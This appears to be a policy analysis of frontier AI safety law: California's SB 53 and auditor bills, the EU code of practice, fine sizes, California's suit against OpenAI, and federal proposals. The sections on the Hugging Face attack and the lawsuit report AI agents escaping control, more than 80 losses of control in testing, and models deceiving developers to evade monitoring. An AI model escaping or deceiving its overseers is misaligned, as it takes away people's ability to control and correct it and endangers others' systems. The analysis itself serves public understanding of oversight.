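| Publish and follow | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
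| Publish and follow | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Audit | California's AB 1405 | Auditors must register and be independent, but developers need not hire one | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| Label | California's SB 813 | Auditors must meet state criteria to call themselves independent verification organisations | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Loss of the designation |

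### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He objected that SB 1047 set stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

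California's new law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of models it uses only internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance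 with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 still lets each developer decide how strict to be. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company could comply with the law by setting a threshold that none of its models will reach for years and explaining that it seldom uses outside testers.

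A developer can also change its framework at any time. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't have to warn anyone beforehand, so it can drop a promise that is about to become burdensome.

However, SB 53 weakens the common excuse that a model's advice on making a weapon is harmless because a rival's model gives the same advice. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people could find elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), so a developer can't use that excuse under this definition. Meta's 2025 framework left much more room for it.

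Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version required audits only from 2030, to give AI auditing firms time to grow, but the final law does not require them. According to a separate analysis from the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

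Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it gave up less by supporting the bill than a company without one would have. Lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Partly for that reason, they made the voluntary practice mandatory.

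### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. Auditors may not do this work if a business interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. Anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months can't help audit it. Accenture plans to develop products with Anthropic, so the rule on business interests might bar it from auditing Anthropic under this law.

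SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with expertise in AI risk. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful company might buy an audit for that protection, but careless companies don't have to. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told lawmakers that the two bills could add to a patchwork of conflicting standards. OpenAI supported both bills.

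On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed up this work. The order calls SB 53's duties "baseline requirements" and asks experts to consider stronger ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, state agencies had until 16 November to recommend whether the law should require auditors inside frontier labs, outside verification of safety filings, and an independently tested "kill switch". The first two requirements would turn California's voluntary audit system into a mandatory minimum.

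### Europe's code of practice

The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a minimum standard of conduct. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, but the Act does not specify how low it must be. A code of practice published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, fills in some of the detail.

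Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and reports on their models, and in most cases to use independent evaluators. They still define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, but must justify their choices to the regulator.

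Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta signed none, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Meta's refusal therefore exempts it from less than staying outside a voluntary pledge would, and the other companies' signatures are weaker evidence than signing such a pledge that they willingly accept burdens they could have avoided.

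### Are the fines large enough?

The table compares the highest possible fines in California and Europe with a company's annual revenue. Alphabet took in about $350 billion in 2024.

| Annual revenue | California's maximum for one violation, as a share of revenue | EU maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | 0.2% | €15 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | $600 million |
| $350 billion | 0.0003% | $10.5 billion |

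Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion expects a new model to earn $1 billion a year, and its framework requires a test that would delay the release by a week. Skipping the test saves the company about $19 million in sales. If the state has a 40% chance of detecting and proving the breach, the expected fine in California is $400,000. The company would have to commit about 48 separate violations before skipping the test became unprofitable, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. At the same 40% chance, the expected fine under the EU's maximum would exceed the sales lost in a delay of about 12 weeks.

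If a court found that a developer had lied about its safety tests, the developer could lose customers as well as pay a fine, and other plaintiffs could cite the finding. But only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a breach may go unpunished if that office lacks the time or expertise to pursue it.

### A disputed breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having a high capability for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that the company had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded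 that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but a promise with two plausible readings is still hard to enforce. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant before it could fine the company.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness in SB 53, which doesn't clearly require developers to report such an incident. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody has reported either from the attack. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One of the proposals in Newsom's order would settle the question for future cases by adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack"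 to the definition of a reportable incident, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its public benefit corporation in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, both much older than SB 53:

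- Business and Professions Code section 17200 and the sections that follow, known as the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices;
- Civil Code section 3494, which lets public authorities act to end a public nuisance.

The caption doesn't cite SB 53, which begins at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code. But a case under section 17200 can still involve SB 53, because that section's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff base a claim on breaches of other laws.

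Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed protections during training, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI's conduct posed to other people's computers, so it does not depend on whether the company misled anyone.

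Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* adds that he listed a technical report, a separate independent report, warnings to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. No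 court has tested the allegations.

Pusateri's point about other labs could help OpenAI if the court considers what precautions are reasonable in the industry. It is a weaker answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own safeguards. A safeguard can fail without making an earlier description of it false, so California will have a stronger case if it can show that OpenAI described monitoring it wasn't doing.

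OpenAI already faced similar claims in Florida, which sued the company and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The state's Attorney General accuses them of "falsely assuring users it was safe", among other things. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive trade practices law.

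### What consumer-protection law does to a pledge

California's Unfair Competition Law can make a voluntary pledge expensive to break even if no AI law requires the pledge. The state can argue that the promise was likely to deceive the public, without proving that the company signed a contract or that a particular customer relied on the promise. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a judge has some discretion over how to count violations. If a judge counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, or 2,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

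The same threat can discourage honest companies from making clear promises. In the numerical model, a penalty of 500 is enough to keep free-riders from signing a pledge of strictness 40. If outsiders wrongly accuse a credible developer 5% of the time when events test the pledge, it nets

60 − 0.5 × 0.05 × F.

This reaches zero at F = 2,400. Penalties between 500 and 2,400 therefore help credible developers stand out, but higher penalties stop them from pledging too. If outsiders made mistakes 10% of the time, the upper limit would fall to 1,200. Courts can widen the range by distinguishing carefully between a company that lied and one whose precautions failed.

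A company worried about such suits could make its promises vague or say nothing. SB 53 partly prevents silence by requiring large developers to publish a framework and describe their approach to each required subject. Nuisance claims also reduce the benefit of silence, because the state can sue over dangerous conduct whatever the company has said.

### Did developers rewrite their frameworks for the law?

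There is no good evidence that these laws caused developers to strengthen their safety frameworks, weaken them or make them vaguer. Some developers did weaken theirs around the time that SB 53 took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law was the cause. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, but the reasons it gave concerned its tests, its rivals and slow governments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published conditions that depended on their rivals' conduct before Newsom signed SB 53.

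There is better evidence that companies separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go further than the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also separate from its Preparedness Framework. A company that keeps its more ambitious promises out of the framework SB 53 requires can argue that breaking them doesn't violate its duty to follow that framework. It still risks a claim that it misled the public.

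This separation may be sensible because it lets a company try out new safeguards in the voluntary document without having lawyers check whether each sentence could lead to a fine. But outsiders have to read both documents to find out which promises the state can enforce directly.

### The federal bills

The most prominent frontier AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with support from both parties on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend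 a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

A bill that OpenAI backs would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI and its rivals would then have to accept evaluators by law.

In October Politico reported that Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill as requiring developers to test their models, report the findings and undergo regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't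 depend on the result.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that had escaped their developers' control, according to CNA. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

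Involving a judge could protect developers from a rash or political decision, but it could also cause delays in an emergency. Anthropic has its own reasons to want that protection, since the Pentagon excluded it in February and the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

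| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hassabis's standards body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it would bind | Developers that invest heavily in AI research, in tiers | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | At first, only companies that volunteer |
| Who could stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No one with legal power, while it remained voluntary |
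| Effect on state law | Uniform national standards in place of a patchwork | Overrides some state laws | None without legislation |
| Status | Introduced in the House | Private draft | Under discussion among developers |

(The size thresholds in the middle column come from the June 2026 framework on which Anthropic based the draft.)

Both bills would probably cover all the leading American developers, so a careful company would have fewer unrestrained rivals at home. The standards body that Hassabis proposed would cover that company's strongest competitors only if they chose to join or lawmakers later made membership compulsory. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, writes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a standards body.

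### A floor that is also a ceiling

A federal law that overrides state law caps what states can require, though companies can still do more voluntarily. If Congress replaced a California minimum strictness of 30 with a national minimum of 20, a free-rider would lower its strictness from 30 to 20. In the numerical model, the pledge that separates credible developers from free-riders would fall from 50 to 40, so the most careful developers could relax as well.

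California sets no such number, so developers there decide how strict to be. A federal law with compulsory audits would be stricter than SB 53 on audits. California would lose more if the federal law also stopped it from adopting the stronger rules that Newsom's experts were considering, such as verified safety filings or a kill switch. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments. The law could stop California from adding to any of these standards if a court read it broadly.

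Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that statement if its federal rules are strong enough, but it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to be stricter.

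Companies reasonably want to avoid 50 different reporting systems. Congress could address this by standardising the forms and deadlines while letting states set stricter safety requirements. It is uncertain whether Congress will pass anything. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety legislation, but those majorities will face a Republican president. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

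### Self-regulation under supervision

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains why FINRA has more power than an ordinary industry association. Every brokerage firm must belong to it, and its rules need the approval of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can fine firms or bar them from the business, and firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

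Thomas wants Congress to give a similar role to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include every major frontier developer except xAI. Companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join. Each would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a new federal agency would have the final say. For example, a developer whose model scored above a limit on a test for biological risk would have to pass further tests before releasing it. The forum could suspend the model and fine a developer that released it anyway.

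Such a body could update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A law that authorised the companies to set common rules could also protect them from the antitrust claims they would risk by privately agreeing to slow down.

Thomas argues that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because competition "left it no choice". This overstates the evidence, because the company also faced no penalty for withdrawing. Compulsory membership would help with both problems, since rivals would face the same rule and could be fined for breaking it.

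FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms, so no single one dominates it, but the AI companies in a body with about a dozen members could write rules that suited them all. To prevent this, Thomas proposes independent directors, whistleblower protection and a supervising agency willing to intervene. He thinks the rules would be a minor barrier to new competitors, because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. Whether he is right depends on where Congress sets the threshold for membership.

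Financial supervision can also fail, as it did when Bernie Madoff ran a huge fraud while FINRA oversaw his firm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments have repeatedly shown their limits in finance and aviation. She says that testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. The Hassabis body could not impose that requirement as long as it was voluntary.

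### Who and what the laws miss

SB 53 gives smaller frontier developers few duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face civil penalties. Because SB 53 measures size by revenue, a start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would count as small, even if it trained one of the world's most powerful models. Both federal proposals could cover such a company, because their size tests also include research spending.

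SB 53 doesn't apply to models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but better methods may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. Lawmakers acknowledged in the text that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, and told a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

SB 53 covers sufficiently large open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer must publish its risk assessments by the time it releases the model, but it can't recall the weights afterwards or control what other people do with them. Someone who cheaply removes a model's safeguards may have no duties, because SB 53 is aimed at those who train frontier models. The EU exempts some open-source models from its documentation rules, but not those that pose a systemic risk.

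The laws also have limited reach over foreign developers. SB 53 doesn't exempt them, but California could struggle to investigate or collect a fine from a company with no American staff or assets. The EU Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, but a Chinese developer that stays out of Europe can ignore it. Under any of the federal proposals, a careful American company would still have to compete with such developers.

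The models that companies use internally may be their most dangerous, because they can be more capable than anything on sale and have fewer safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state keeps these summaries confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents customers and recruits from using them to judge a developer. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer releases a model, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for the experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack while it used them only internally.
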